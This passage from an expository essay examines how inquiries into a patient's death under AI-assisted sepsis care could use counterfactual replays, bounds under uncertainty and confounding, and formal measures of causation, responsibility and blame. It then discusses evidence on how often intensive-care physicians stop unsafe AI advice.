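The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable because states 0 and 2 were equally likely in the recorded step and neither occurred. The record therefore gives no reason to favour one over the other, and the answer should have stayed at 0.6. The increase arises because state 1 won the race, so the runners for the other two states must each have had at least a certain amount of bad luck. This minimum is the same for both, which makes the difference in their luck matter less and the difference in their speed matter more, so the favourite,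 state 2, wins more often.

To exclude such results, they add an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, the outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the replay than it ordinarily would be, and an outcome that was possible but didn't occur can't be more likely. In the toy example, states 0 and 2 can then have probabilities of at most 0.4 and 0.6. Since these limits add up to 1, the probabilities must equal them.

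For the patient who died on A, the assumption means the chance of survival on B can't exceed B's general rate of 70%. With both assumptions, Lally and colleagues' formulas give a range of 50% to 70%. The formulas apply stability only to the recorded outcome. If it also held for the patients who survived on A, the answer would again be 50%. The 70% limit excludes the model with different bacteria, in which A's failure is a reason to expect B to work. But doctors do reason this way when one antibiotic fails and they suspect a resistant infection. An expert who doubts either assumption can drop it, and the formulas still give limits, though wider ones.

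The same formulas apply to the patient who moved to the middling state on ventilation. The table compares what each approach implies about how that patient would have done on vasopressors.

| | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked bad, middling, good | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Ranked middling, bad, good | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| Limits with stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0% | 30–67% | 33–70% |
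| Limits for every compatible model | 0–33% | 0–67% | 0–100% |

For a whole course of treatment, the limits for each round combine into a set of possible replays. In the sepsis simulator with a single decision-maker, the assumptions made little difference to these limits. The upper and lower limits on a transition were 0.138 apart on average with both assumptions and 0.140 with neither. The gap is small partly because some of the simulator's transitions have probabilities as low as about one in 10,000, which often leaves little room for a wide one. The uncertainty still accumulates over the rounds.

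To see how much the choice of model could matter, Lally and colleagues scored the treatments that looked best under the Gumbel-max model under the least favourable compatible model instead. In the sepsis simulator, these treatments averaged −85, compared with 1,660 for treatments chosen with that worst case in mind. In a separate comparison, using a recorded course that had ended very badly, neither approach found treatments that reliably did better than the record.

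That result is discouraging for inquiries into deaths, and replaying step 10 would be even harder. In these experiments, the patient's state fully determines the action. The clinician's reviews are partly random, so a replay of the override would also need limits on how the clinician would have responded.

### When the probabilities are uncertain as well

All of these limits require the analyst to know the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) removes that requirement. It estimates a confidence interval for each probability from recorded cases, then finds the lowest and highest answers over every set of probabilities within the intervals and every causal model that fits those probabilities. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the final limits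 contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

Suppose a hospital knows each survival rate only to within five percentage points. For the patient who died on A, the range of possible answers then grows from 50–100% to 36–100%. The 36% comes from combining a 45% survival rate on A with a 65% rate on B.

More records help, but only up to a point. In a simple grid environment, Lally and colleagues estimated the score the best policy would have achieved in recorded cases. The table shows the average limits.

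| Runs used to learn the probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 |

A hundred times as much data raises the lower limit by 58 points and lowers the upper limit by nine. The range can't get any narrower than in the last row, where 138 points of uncertainty remain because the causal model is still unknown. The archive of intensive-care records that Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez used had fewer than 16,000 patients, and a patient's condition is far more complicated than a position on a grid.

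The paper also looks for the smallest number of changed actions that would have reached a target score, on average, under even the least favourable model. An analysis based on the Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number. An inquiry that made this error would conclude that one override would have been enough, when the evidence supports that claim only for two or three overrides together.

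### What the doctor saw and nobody wrote down

The limits also depend on the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and hospital records often violate it. Lally and colleagues make this assumption, and Triantafyllou and colleagues leave such factors to future work. If there is hidden confounding, the true answer can lie outside the limits.

Suppose pale patients survive 30% of the time and other patients 80% of the time, and choosing A or B doesn't change whether any patient survives. Doctors notice pallor but don't record it, and they tend to give pale patients A. Of 100 patients on A, 80 are pale, so 24 of the pale patients and 16 of the others survive. Of 100 patients on B, 20 are pale, so 6 of the pale patients and 64 of the others survive. The recorded survival rates are therefore 40% on A and 70% on B. An analyst who attributes the difference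 to the treatments will conclude that a patient who died on A would have lived on B with a probability of at least 50%, when the true probability is zero.

If the analyst admits that such a factor may exist and has only these records, the range is 0% to 100%. Nobody observed how the patients who received A would have done on B, and the patients who received B may have been quite different from them.

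A trial can help here. Suppose that, in the earlier example of patients with mild and severe illness, nobody records severity and doctors always give A to severe cases and B to mild ones. The hospital's records show survival rates of 20% on A and 90% on B. A trial that ignores severity finds 40% on A and 70% on B.

Doctors would ordinarily give B to half the patients, and 90% of those patients survive on it. For B to save 70% overall, it must save 50% of the other half, to whom doctors would give A. The limits for a patient in that half who died are then 37.5% and 62.5%, the same as if the chart had included severity, because the doctor's choice served as a record of what the doctor saw. Lally and colleagues note that Ang Li and Judea Pearl have derived general limits from this combination of trial and ordinary data.

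In a hospital, overrides are especially prone to hidden confounding. Unlike the simulated clinician, a real one may override the AI because the patient looks worse than expected from the numbers. Patients whose clinicians overrode the AI would then differ from the rest in ways the chart doesn't show. The AI's recommendations are less prone to this because they depend only on the AI's inputs, which a hospital can store in full.

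### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid objected to this way of reasoning in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). The three models of treatments A and B make the same predictions about every possible trial. Dawid regarded the differences between such models as metaphysical and argued that a scientific conclusion should not depend on them. He also criticised the idea that each patient has a fixed outcome under each treatment, calling it fatalism. If survival involves real chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened to this patient on B.

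The objection doesn't affect a doctor choosing a treatment, who can compare 40% with 70% without knowing how many patients would survive on both. Dawid separated such questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects, such as whether A was the reason this patient died. An inquiry into a death deals with the second kind, which Dawid accepted is much harder to answer without counterfactuals.

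Pearl replies that counterfactual claims can be tested when the unobserved factors persist. Someone who measures the current through a resistor at one voltage can say what it would have been at another, and can check this by changing the voltage, because the resistance stays the same. Similarly, in the model with different bacteria, a laboratory could test whether the patient's bacteria were resistant to A and sensitive to B if the hospital kept a blood sample. Survival rates alone can't distinguish the three models, but other evidence about this patient might.

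This works only if the noise stands for a lasting factor. If the patient's survival depended on a clot that happened to form an hour after treatment, there is nothing left to test.

Another reply is to report the limits, which don't depend on choosing between models that fit the same data. Dawid himself, with Monica Musio and Stephen Fienberg, derived limits on the probability of causation in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2016). Reporting them still requires assuming that each patient has an outcome under each treatment, so it doesn't remove the worry about fatalism. But limits do show how much of an answer comes from the data, so Dawid's objection is much stronger against a single figure, such as 50% or 82%, than against a range.

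### Replaying software agents

If the decision-makers and their surroundings are all software, investigators may be able to rerun a decision. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey by Liu and Li (2026), describes several ways to do this with agents built on language models. The investigator deletes or replaces one step in the agent's record, runs the agent again from that point and compares the results. One method, CausalFlow, replaces a step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run changes from failure to success. Another, C3, keeps the history before a decision fixed and tries several alternative messages or actions for one agent in a group.

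A faithful replay needs snapshots of the environment and the random seeds, as well as the text of what the agent read and wrote. Liu and Li point out that hidden state, irreversible operations and external services that have since changed can all invalidate the comparison. A seed is the number a program starts from when it generates its apparently random choices, so reusing the seed reproduces those choices.

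A stored seed serves as the noise variable. The program can reuse it, so there is no need to infer the noise from the record, and each replay has one definite result. With fresh randomness, the replay is an ordinary forecast from the changed step onwards. If treatments A and B were options in a program and A had failed, replaying the case with B and a new seed would succeed with probability 70%, B's general success rate, even if B would have failed with the stored seed.

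Fresh randomness can also make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of runs from a certain step onward, whatever it does at that step. An investigator who changes the step and reruns the agent once has a 30% chance of seeing the failure turn into a success. Repeated runs with the original step would reveal the mistake, because they would succeed just as often.

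Even with a stored seed, if the replayed agent takes one more step than the original did, every later random number may be used for a different decision than in the record. Programmers can avoid this by giving each decision its own seed, so that an extra step does not change the random numbers used for later decisions.

More fundamentally, the seed's effect depends on how the program turns random numbers into choices. For example, a language model might list the possible next words in a fixed order, add up their probabilities in turn, and pick the word at which the total passes the random number. A different order would leave the probabilities the same but could change the counterfactual result, just as a different ranking did for the patient's states. Here, at least, investigators can look up the order in the program, but it is less clear that the order should matter. If an agent would have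 avoided an error only because of the order in which its vocabulary is stored, that is a poor reason to say that the changed step would have prevented the error. Running the changed step with many seeds shows whether the improvement is more than such an accident.

Investigators who have the AI's model and random seeds can calculate exactly what it would have recommended for any condition the replayed patient might reach. No such seed exists for the patient or the clinician, so their part of the replay still depends on a ranking, a model such as Gumbel-max, or a range.

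## From effect to cause, responsibility and blame

If investigators accept the assumptions behind the 82%, they know how likely the override was to prevent the death. They still don't know whether the clinician caused the death, how much responsibility the clinician bears, or whether anyone should blame the clinician. Researchers use four notions to answer these questions:

- A but-for cause is an action without which the outcome would not have occurred.
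- An actual cause may fail that test, but it makes a difference once the analyst fixes certain other facts.
- The degree of responsibility is a number from 0 to 1. It is lower when more has to change before the action makes a difference.
- The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations that the person thought possible, or should have thought possible, before acting.

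In every replay of step 10 where the override prevents the death, accepting the AI's recommendation was a but-for cause. The probability that it was a but-for cause is therefore at least 82%, and it could be higher because another treatment might have worked in some of the remaining replays. The AI's recommendation may also be a but-for cause, if the clinician would have accepted a better one. One death can have many but-for causes, as the search for single life-saving changes showed.

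### When either order is enough

In other cases the but-for test identifies no cause. Suppose a drug pump starts if either the AI or the clinician orders the drug. Both order it, and the drug kills the patient. Either order alone would have started the pump, so neither is a but-for cause of the death.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that deals with such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the definition. In the 2001 and 2005 versions, the analyst may first change some other facts (a contingency) and then test whether the outcome depended on an action. If the AI had not ordered the drug, the patient's death would have depended on the clinician's order, so the clinician's order is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the AI's order.

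The 2015 version lets the analyst hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. The AI did order the drug, so the analyst can't assume otherwise when testing the clinician's order. Only the two orders together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". The disagreement is partly about words, since Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this version.

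Holding facts fixed is useful when one event pre-empts another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. But if the analyst removes Suzy's throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause and his is not. This only works if the model records whose rock hit the bottle, because the two throws are otherwise indistinguishable.

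The choice of variables can also decide whether a clinician counts as a cause. Suppose the hospital's software has one field for the AI's orders and another for drugs that only the clinician ordered. When both order the drug, the second field reads "no". If the analyst holds that field at "no" and removes the AI's order, the pump never starts, so the AI's order is a cause. Removing the clinician's order changes nothing, and that order isn't a cause or part of one under any of the three versions.

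Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure and defends the result on the grounds that the variables in a model show what the analyst cares about. That defence is reasonable if the analyst chose the variables for the purpose, but in an inquiry they may be just the fields a software company decided to store. An investigator who finds only one cause should check whether a record of both orders would give the same answer.

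### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the contingencies into a measure. If the analyst must change at least $k$ other facts before the outcome depends on an action, the degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

For the clinician who ordered the drug, the only other fact that has to change is the AI's order, so $k$ is 1 and the clinician's degree of responsibility is one half. The AI's is also one half. If the pump had required both orders, either party could have prevented the death by not ordering the drug. Both orders would then be but-for causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1.

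Degrees of responsibility therefore don't have to add up to 1. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1. When the vote is 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote can change the result, so each vote has a degree of one sixth. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

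Suzy's degree of responsibility still depends on the model. It is one half in the model that records only the throws. It is 1 in the model that also records the hits, because holding "Billy's rock did not hit" at its actual value requires no change. But we then have to imagine Billy throwing accurately and missing an intact bottle. If the analyst rejects this scenario as unreasonable, her degree is again one half.

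*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the definition that accounts for how normal a contingency is. This brings the results closer to ordinary judgments, but two investigators may disagree about what is normal on a busy ward.

### What the clinician should have known

A clinician can have full responsibility in this sense and still deserve no blame. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad in which one of ten marksmen has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

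To calculate blame, the analyst lists the situations the person considered possible before acting, works out the degree of responsibility in each, and averages these degrees using the probabilities the person assigned:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{\text{situations}} \text{responsibility} \times \text{probability}.$$

Return to the pump that starts on either order. Say the clinician sees a 10% chance that the drug would kill this patient and, independently, an 80% chance that the AI will order it too. If the drug is lethal, the clinician's degree of responsibility is one half when the AI also orders it and 1 when the AI doesn't. The degree of blame is

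$$0.1 \times (0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1) = 0.06.$$

Suppose the patient's chart contained a warning that would have led anyone who read it to put the danger at 90%. Using that belief, the degree of blame becomes 0.54. Nothing about the death is different, so the degree of responsibility is still one half. An inquiry has to decide whether to use the beliefs the clinician had or the ones the clinician should have had. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and a lawyer argues that the doctor should have known and checked.

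They also consider the doctor's beliefs after the death. Using these beliefs will usually give a higher degree of blame, because the death is evidence that the treatment was dangerous. The 82% also relies on hindsight, because it uses the record after step 10. An inquiry that treats it as a measure of blame judges the clinician on information the clinician did not yet have.

### Blameworthiness without a replay

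Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the chance of the bad outcome under the chosen action $a$ with its chance under an alternative $a'$. Both probabilities describe what the person believed, or should have believed, before acting. The difference is

$$\delta = \max\left(0,\; P(\text{bad outcome} \mid do(a)) - P(\text{bad outcome} \mid do(a'))\right).$$

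Treatments A and B have death rates of 60% and 30%, so choosing A has a $\delta$ of 0.3. Calculating $\delta$ requires only the two death rates, which a randomised trial can measure. But the average degree of responsibility depends on how many patients die on A who would have lived on B, so it differs between the three models that fit the same survival rates.

| | Average responsibility for choosing A | $\delta$ for choosing A |
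|---|---|---|
| One scale of resilience | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Independent luck | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Different bacteria | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In the model with different bacteria, 60 of every 100 patients die under A but would have survived under B, while 30 survive under A but would have died under B. The average degree of responsibility counts only the 60. For a clinician who can't tell the patients apart, it seems fairer to weigh the losses against the gains, as $\delta$ does. Investigators who only want to judge the quality of a decision can therefore avoid most of the trouble with rankings and unobserved noise. They need the replay for the separate question of whether this decision made the difference to this patient.

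Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also take into account what the alternative would have cost the person. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we wouldn't normally blame Bob for Tom's death. They multiply $\delta$ by

$$\frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N},$$

where $c$ is the cost of an action and $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger $N$ gives cost less weight. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result over all the alternatives.

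If $N$ is 10 and choosing B means overriding the AI, which takes the clinician 2 more units of time and effort than accepting A, the clinician's blameworthiness is 0.24 instead of 0.30. If the hospital demands a written justification and a senior colleague's signature for every override, overriding might take 6 more units than accepting A, and blameworthiness falls to 0.12. That seems fair to the clinician, but the formula does not assign the difference in blame to the hospital that made overriding so difficult. An inquiry would have to examine that policy as a separate action.

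Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also make intention part of moral responsibility, and define it separately from blameworthiness. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends the operation but not the death that may follow. A clinician who accepts an AI's recommendation presumably doesn't intend the harm that may follow either, so investigators of ordinary treatment failures will be concerned mostly with knowledge and cost.

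### Groups in which nobody seems to blame

A clinician who is certain that the AI will order the drug anyway has a $\delta$ of zero, since withholding their own order wouldn't change the outcome. If the AI's designers were just as certain that the clinician would order it, their $\delta$ for letting the AI order it would also be zero. Nobody would then be blameworthy, although together they could easily have prevented the death.

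*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses this problem with an example of 100 fishermen on a lake. If at least ten overfish, the fish die out. Each fisherman reasonably expects ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too. Each is almost blameless individually.

They first calculate blameworthiness for groups. The analyst asks how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the group had coordinated, then reduces the result according to how difficult coordination would have been. If the fishermen had no common language, even the whole group has little blame. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

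If coordination between the clinician and the AI's designers would certainly have prevented the death, and the cost of coordinating lowers their blameworthiness by a tenth, the group's blameworthiness is 0.9. Neither could have prevented the death alone, so they share this equally, at 0.45 each. The clinician can't persuade an AI to hold back during treatment, but the hospital and the designers could have required two orders before the pump starts. Any group that could have coordinated must therefore include someone with the power to change the system.

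This definition covers only settings where each member acts once. Friedenberg and Halpern leave longer sequences to future work. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) cites an extension by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022). They used actual causation to attribute responsibility in sequential decisions where each decision-maker sees only part of the situation.

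Sequences are harder because later decisions can act like Billy's rock. Suppose an override at step 10 would have raised the patient's blood pressure, but the AI would then have recommended stopping all treatment too early, the clinician would have accepted, and the patient would have died anyway. Accepting the recommendation at step 10 was therefore not a but-for cause of the death. It was still an actual cause under the 2015 version if the patient survives on vasopressors when the analyst holds all later actions at their recorded values.

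But in that replay, the recovering patient still gets treatments chosen for someone sicker. An investigator who considers that too abnormal would reject the contingency, and therefore also the verdict that step 10 was a cause.

### When the AI decides whether to ask

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that these earlier methods can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, and that the methods don't hold an AI to the standard of knowledge it ought to meet. Unlike in the sepsis simulator, the AI in the arrangement they study decides a case itself when it is confident and flags it for a person when it isn't.

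Their method has two parts. For the system as a whole, they compare its error rate with people's error rate when they work alone, and reduce the difference if the system saves time or money. If the system errs in 6% of cases and people alone in 4%, adopting it has a blameworthiness of 0.02 before any reduction. This number concerns the decision to deploy the system, so an inquiry can use it to examine the hospital's choice and not only the clinician's.

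One method classifies a single bad outcome as inevitable if a person working alone would have made the same error, and as avoidable otherwise.

| | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The person who decided |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag the case | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

In the last row, flagging the case would have made no difference. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI and the designer responsible because an AI should always consider whether asking for help might prevent harm. That may be a good standard for designers, but breaking it did not affect the outcome, so it would be clearer to call this a fault in the system than responsibility for the harm.

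The scheme also has trouble with cases where the AI's output misleads the person. The error is avoidable because the person would have decided correctly alone. Under the table's rule, the AI and the designer of the flagging are therefore responsible. But the reason given for this rule is that flagging the case could have prevented the error, and here the AI did flag it.

The clinician reviews the recommendation at step 10, as in every round, so we can treat the case as flagged. The AI and its designers bear all the responsibility if the clinician would have chosen vasopressors without the AI, and the clinician bears it all if they would have chosen ventilation anyway. The replay behind the 82% can't show which applies, because it keeps the AI's advice.

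### Gaps and diffusion

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test. A person is responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. When something goes wrong, there is a responsibility gap if nobody meets this test and diffusion of responsibility if more than one person does.

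One of their examples has the same structure as the pump that starts on either order. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. In the example, both refuse, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the other could still have refused, so neither is responsible. This is true even if the board decides first, because the board can't guarantee what the governor will do and the governor can't overrule the board's refusal.

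A fixed order does close the gap when one person acts last and can always prevent the harm. That person is then responsible whenever the harm occurs. The simulated clinician has the final choice of treatment in each round and can replace anything the AI recommends. If a single round were certain to decide the outcome and at least one treatment were safe, the clinician alone would be responsible for every death.

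A hospital could therefore eliminate responsibility gaps on paper by giving a clinician the final say. Under this test, the clinician can be responsible even without knowing which treatment was safe or having time to find out. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits the car from behind. The car driver is responsible because driving on would have avoided the crash, but the lorry driver, who couldn't have braked in time, is not.

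With only a clinician and an AI, one can check for gaps using a small table of their possible actions. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is very hard in general, even when everyone acts only once and in a fixed order. There are no gaps only if, for every combination of actions that ends badly, someone had an action that would have prevented the bad outcome however the others responded. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of people and systems.

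Guarantees are also rare with real patients. If the best treatment succeeds 82% of the time, nobody can guarantee survival, so under the strict test nobody is responsible for any death. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) replaces guarantees with probabilities. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

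The calculation starts with the chance of a crash when a given group of cars behaves as it did and the others do their best to prevent one:

- If neither car brakes, a crash is certain.
- If only the second car brakes, the chance is 0.6.
- If only the first car brakes, the chance is 0.2.
- If both brake, the chance is $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$.

The Shapley value then gives the two cars the shares

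$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.2) = 0.64, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.6) = 0.24.$$

The first car gets more because it was better able to stop. The remaining 0.12 goes to nobody, since even the best behaviour would have left that much risk. This gap is more reasonable than the one in the clemency case, where two parties could have prevented the death and neither is responsible.

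These shares are based on the chances before anyone reached the junction. They use no evidence about whether the brakes would have worked on this occasion, so they are not a finding about this particular crash. Mu and Najib also say they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility.

The table shows the different measures for a pump that starts if either the AI or the clinician orders the drug, and for one that starts only if both do. In each case both order the drug, which is certain to kill the patient.

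| | Either order starts the pump | Both orders are needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Neither order | Each order |
| Actual cause, 2001 and 2005 versions | Each order | Each order |
| Actual cause, 2015 version | The two orders together | Each order |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ each | 1 each |
| Could have guaranteed prevention | Neither party | Each party |
| Shapley share | ½ each | ½ each |

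The Shapley shares are the same for both pumps, although only the second pump allowed either party to save the patient alone. An inquiry that reports "50% each" leaves out whether refusing would have helped, which is what a clinician would most want to know.

### Does the clinician bear 73.5% of the blame?

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using their decomposition to refine blame. They argue that an inquiry may expect the clinician at step 10 to predict how a treatment will directly affect the patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond later, especially if the clinician has never worked with this version of the AI. They therefore subtract the 26.5% of the effect that passes through the AI's later recommendations, which leaves the clinician with 73.5% of the blame for the action.

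They offer this as an illustration of how the decomposition could improve existing methods, not as a finished theory. It still deserves a close look, because a precise percentage is just what an inquiry might want to quote. The figure depends on four premises:

- The clinician could foresee none of the effect through the AI and all of the rest.
- The 26.5% measures the part of the effect that depended on the AI's responses.
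- A share of a causal effect is also a share of blame.
- The analysis can leave out the AI's designers and the hospital.

Foreseeability is usually partial. By step 10, the clinician had already reviewed several of the AI's recommendations for this patient, so they might have known that the AI usually responds sensibly when blood pressure rises, even if they couldn't predict its next recommendation. If the clinician could foresee half of the effect through the AI, the same arithmetic gives 87% of the blame. The direct effect of a drug is uncertain too. If the clinician could foresee none of the effect through the AI and only 60% of the effect through the patient's condition, the figure falls to 52%.

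The second premise fails because the AI's responses also affect the other shares. Both replays used to calculate the 54.4% for the patient's condition include the AI's new recommendations, and the clinician's later actions also depend on those recommendations. Removing the AI's 26.5% therefore doesn't remove the AI's influence.

A replay that fits the argument better would give the patient vasopressors at step 10, keep the AI's later recommendations as recorded, and let the clinician respond. Its survival rate could be much higher or lower than the 60% left after subtracting the AI's share from 82%. If the model recorded accepted treatments as the clinician's own actions, the clinician would get all the blame.

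As for the third premise, we can't tell from a causal share whether there is any blame to divide. Suppose a well-informed clinician at step 10 would have expected 60% of such patients to survive on vasopressors and 55% on ventilation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's $\delta$ would then be only 0.05. If the two treatments had looked equally good, $\delta$ would be zero, and so would a 73.5% share of the blame. In either case, the replay could still give an 82% chance of survival.

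Causal shares can also exceed 100%, as one did in the gridworld. For example, an override might have helped by 0.6 through the patient's condition and by 0.3 through the clinician's later actions, but the AI might have responded badly and reduced the benefit by 0.2, leaving a total effect of 0.7. A clinician who couldn't foresee the AI's response would get 0.9 out of 0.7, or 129% of the blame. This figure makes sense as a measure of how much more benefit the clinician should have expected than the override would have delivered, but not as a share of blame.

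The last premise matters most if people read the remaining 26.5% as the AI's blame. That figure measures how the AI's later recommendations would have helped the patient after an override that never happened. It leaves out the harm done by the AI's actual recommendation of ventilation at step 10, because the analysis changes only the clinician's action. It also leaves out the training that led the AI to undervalue vasopressors, and a hospital's decision to use that AI. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for an AI's actions should, for now, probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. Using the 26.5% for this would mean holding them responsible for the AI's helpful responses to the override while ignoring its bad advice.

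An investigator could examine the designers by replaying the case with an AI trained on the correct probabilities, and the hospital by replaying it with the clinician deciding alone. Each replay would test a real decision, and the investigator would then ask what the person or organisation that made it should have known at the time. The degrees of blame might add up to more than 100%, because correct training and an override at step 10 might each have been enough to save the patient.

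## Whether the clinician could have been expected to override

The claim that the clinician should have overridden the AI at step 10 may mean that an override would have helped, that the clinician could have made one, or that the clinician should have made one on the evidence available at the time. The 82% figure supports only the first.

Each claim can be true without the others. Vasopressors might have saved the patient even if the clinician couldn't have given them because the hospital had run out. The clinician may have had good reason to override even if the patient would have died on any treatment. And an override that would have saved this patient may have looked like a mistake at the time.

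The simulated clinician can always override the AI, but whether a clinician on a ward can do so depends on working conditions. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and two colleagues list four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. A clinician who sees a recommendation only after treatment has started may have the authority to reject it but no chance to do so. An inquiry can check these conditions from staffing records and software logs, without replaying the case.

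### Right in hindsight, wrong as a policy

Whether the clinician should have overridden the AI depends on how the decision would have turned out across all patients who looked the same at the time. In a made-up example, an AI recommends ventilation for 100 patients with identical charts. Thirty have mottled skin, which a clinician can see at the bedside but which is not in their charts.

| How the patient responds | All patients | With mottled skin |
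|---|---|---|
| Survives on either treatment | 42 | 10 |
| Survives only on ventilation | 36 | 6 |
| Survives only on vasopressors | 18 | 12 |
| Survives on neither | 4 | 2 |

Ventilation saves 78 of the 100 patients and vasopressors save 60. Vasopressors would have saved 18 of the 22 patients who die on ventilation, or 82%. An inquiry that reviewed only those deaths would conclude that an override would probably have saved each patient. But a clinician who overrode the AI for all 100 patients would save those 18 and lose 36 others.

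A clinician who looks at the patient's skin can do better. Of the 30 patients with mottled skin, 22 would survive on vasopressors and 16 on ventilation, so the clinician should override. Of the other 70, 62 would survive on ventilation and 38 on vasopressors, so the clinician should accept. Under this policy, 84 of the 100 patients survive.

Eight patients without mottled skin still die on ventilation, and vasopressors would have saved six of them. An inquiry into one of these deaths could correctly report a 75% chance that an override would have saved the patient, even though the clinician was right to accept the AI's recommendation. Likewise, six patients with mottled skin die because the clinician overrode the AI, although overriding was the right decision for them.

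The example assumes that some patients respond better to the treatment that is worse on average. On the single scale of resilience used earlier, nobody who died on the better treatment would have lived on the worse one. Over many rounds, however, luck after the decision can also make the choice that would have helped differ from the choice the clinician should have made.

To judge the decision at step 10, an investigator could run new simulations from the patient's condition at that moment, some with ventilation and some with vasopressors, using new random draws for each. The 82% figure doesn't provide this comparison. The simulator results also don't support overriding the AI as a general habit, since bad outcomes were about equally common under the AI's policy and the clinician's.

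Evidence from real clinicians also gives little support to a blanket policy. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports an argument that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. These averages can't settle a case where the clinician noticed something the AI couldn't access, such as mottled skin.

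### How often physicians stop unsafe advice

Researchers at a simulation centre in London tested how 38 intensive-care physicians respond to unsafe AI advice. Each physician treated six mannequins as sepsis patients. They examined each patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. They then saw an AI's recommended doses and could change their own. They also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if they were about to be given automatically.

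The researchers had written the AI's recommendations themselves. Each physician received four safe and two unsafe recommendations, and the unsafe ones gave a dose that was far too high or too low. This produced 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The published results swap these two percentages, but the intended reading is clear because the next sentence reports that the unsafe figure rose to 92% when the researchers also counted physicians who asked for a senior or second opinion.

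Junior physicians asked for another opinion more often than senior ones (65% versus 25%). In one unsafe trial per physician, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had planned to stop the unsafe recommendation but agreed to let it go ahead.

We can therefore expect most intensive-care physicians to stop a wildly wrong dose in these conditions. The recommendation at step 10 was less obviously wrong, since ventilation and vasopressors are both ordinary treatments. The physicians in London also differed widely from one another in the doses they chose for the same patient before seeing any advice. When normal practice varies this much, a moderately bad recommendation may not stand out.

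The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped also matters to an inquiry. A third of the trials had unsafe advice, presumably far more than in a hospital. If only one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the trials, about 87% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping safe advice may do no harm if the physician's own choice is equally good. But a physician who stops many safe recommendations will also catch more unsafe ones, so a high rate of catching errors does not by itself show good judgment.

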